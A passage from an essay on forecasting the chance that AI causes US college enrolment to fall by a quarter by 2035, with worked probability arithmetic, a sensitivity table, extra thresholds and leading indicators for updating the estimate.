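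If degrees do lose much of their value, suppose there is a 25% chance that enrolment falls by a quarter in time. Many students would still want a licence, a place to live or somewhere to wait out a bad job market, and colleges could cut their prices. The forecast is then

0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.074

or about 7%, more than twice the base rate. Both AI inputs are judgements, and readers who disagree can see how much difference their own would make.

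| Chance that enrolment then falls by a quarter | If degrees have a 20% chance of losing much of their value | If they have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7% | 14% |
| 50% | 12% | 27% |

Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's expectations might reasonably choose the bottom right corner or a higher figure. Even 27% is far below the confidence people usually express when they say that AI will empty universities.

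One outcome in 2035 will be little evidence of whether 7% was a good estimate, so a forecaster should add other thresholds. A fall of at least 10% is much more likely, at perhaps 30%, because enrolment fell by about that much after 2010 and there will be fewer 18-year-olds. A fall of at least half has perhaps a 1% chance. A fall counts towards each threshold whatever its cause.

Several signs should move the estimate before then:

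- **Pay.** The advantage in earnings that young graduates have over people who stopped at high school shrinks by a quarter within five years.
- **Enrolment rates.** The share of 18- to 24-year-olds in four-year colleges, about 31% in 2022, falls below 27% by 2030. Because this is a share, a smaller number of young people would not cause it.
- **Rules.** Congress allows federal student aid to pay for courses with no human instructor, or states begin to license nurses and teachers who have no degree.
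- **Hiring.** Large employers outside technology drop degree requirements and actually hire many people without degrees, instead of only changing their advertisements.

Suppose one of these signs is five times as likely to appear if a collapse is coming as it is otherwise. Seeing it should raise the forecast from 7% to

(0.07 × 5) / (0.07 × 5 + 0.93) = 0.27

The signs overlap, so a forecaster who has multiplied by five for one sign should not simply multiply by five again for a second. The estimate should fall if AI takes over much of the work of new graduates by 2030 and young people keep enrolling anyway, because that would show that demand for degrees depends less on those jobs than the forecaster assumed. New records on AI tests should change the estimate only a little, since the forecast already accounts for rapid progress. The closure of a few small colleges should also change it only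 a little, since small colleges were closing long before ChatGPT.
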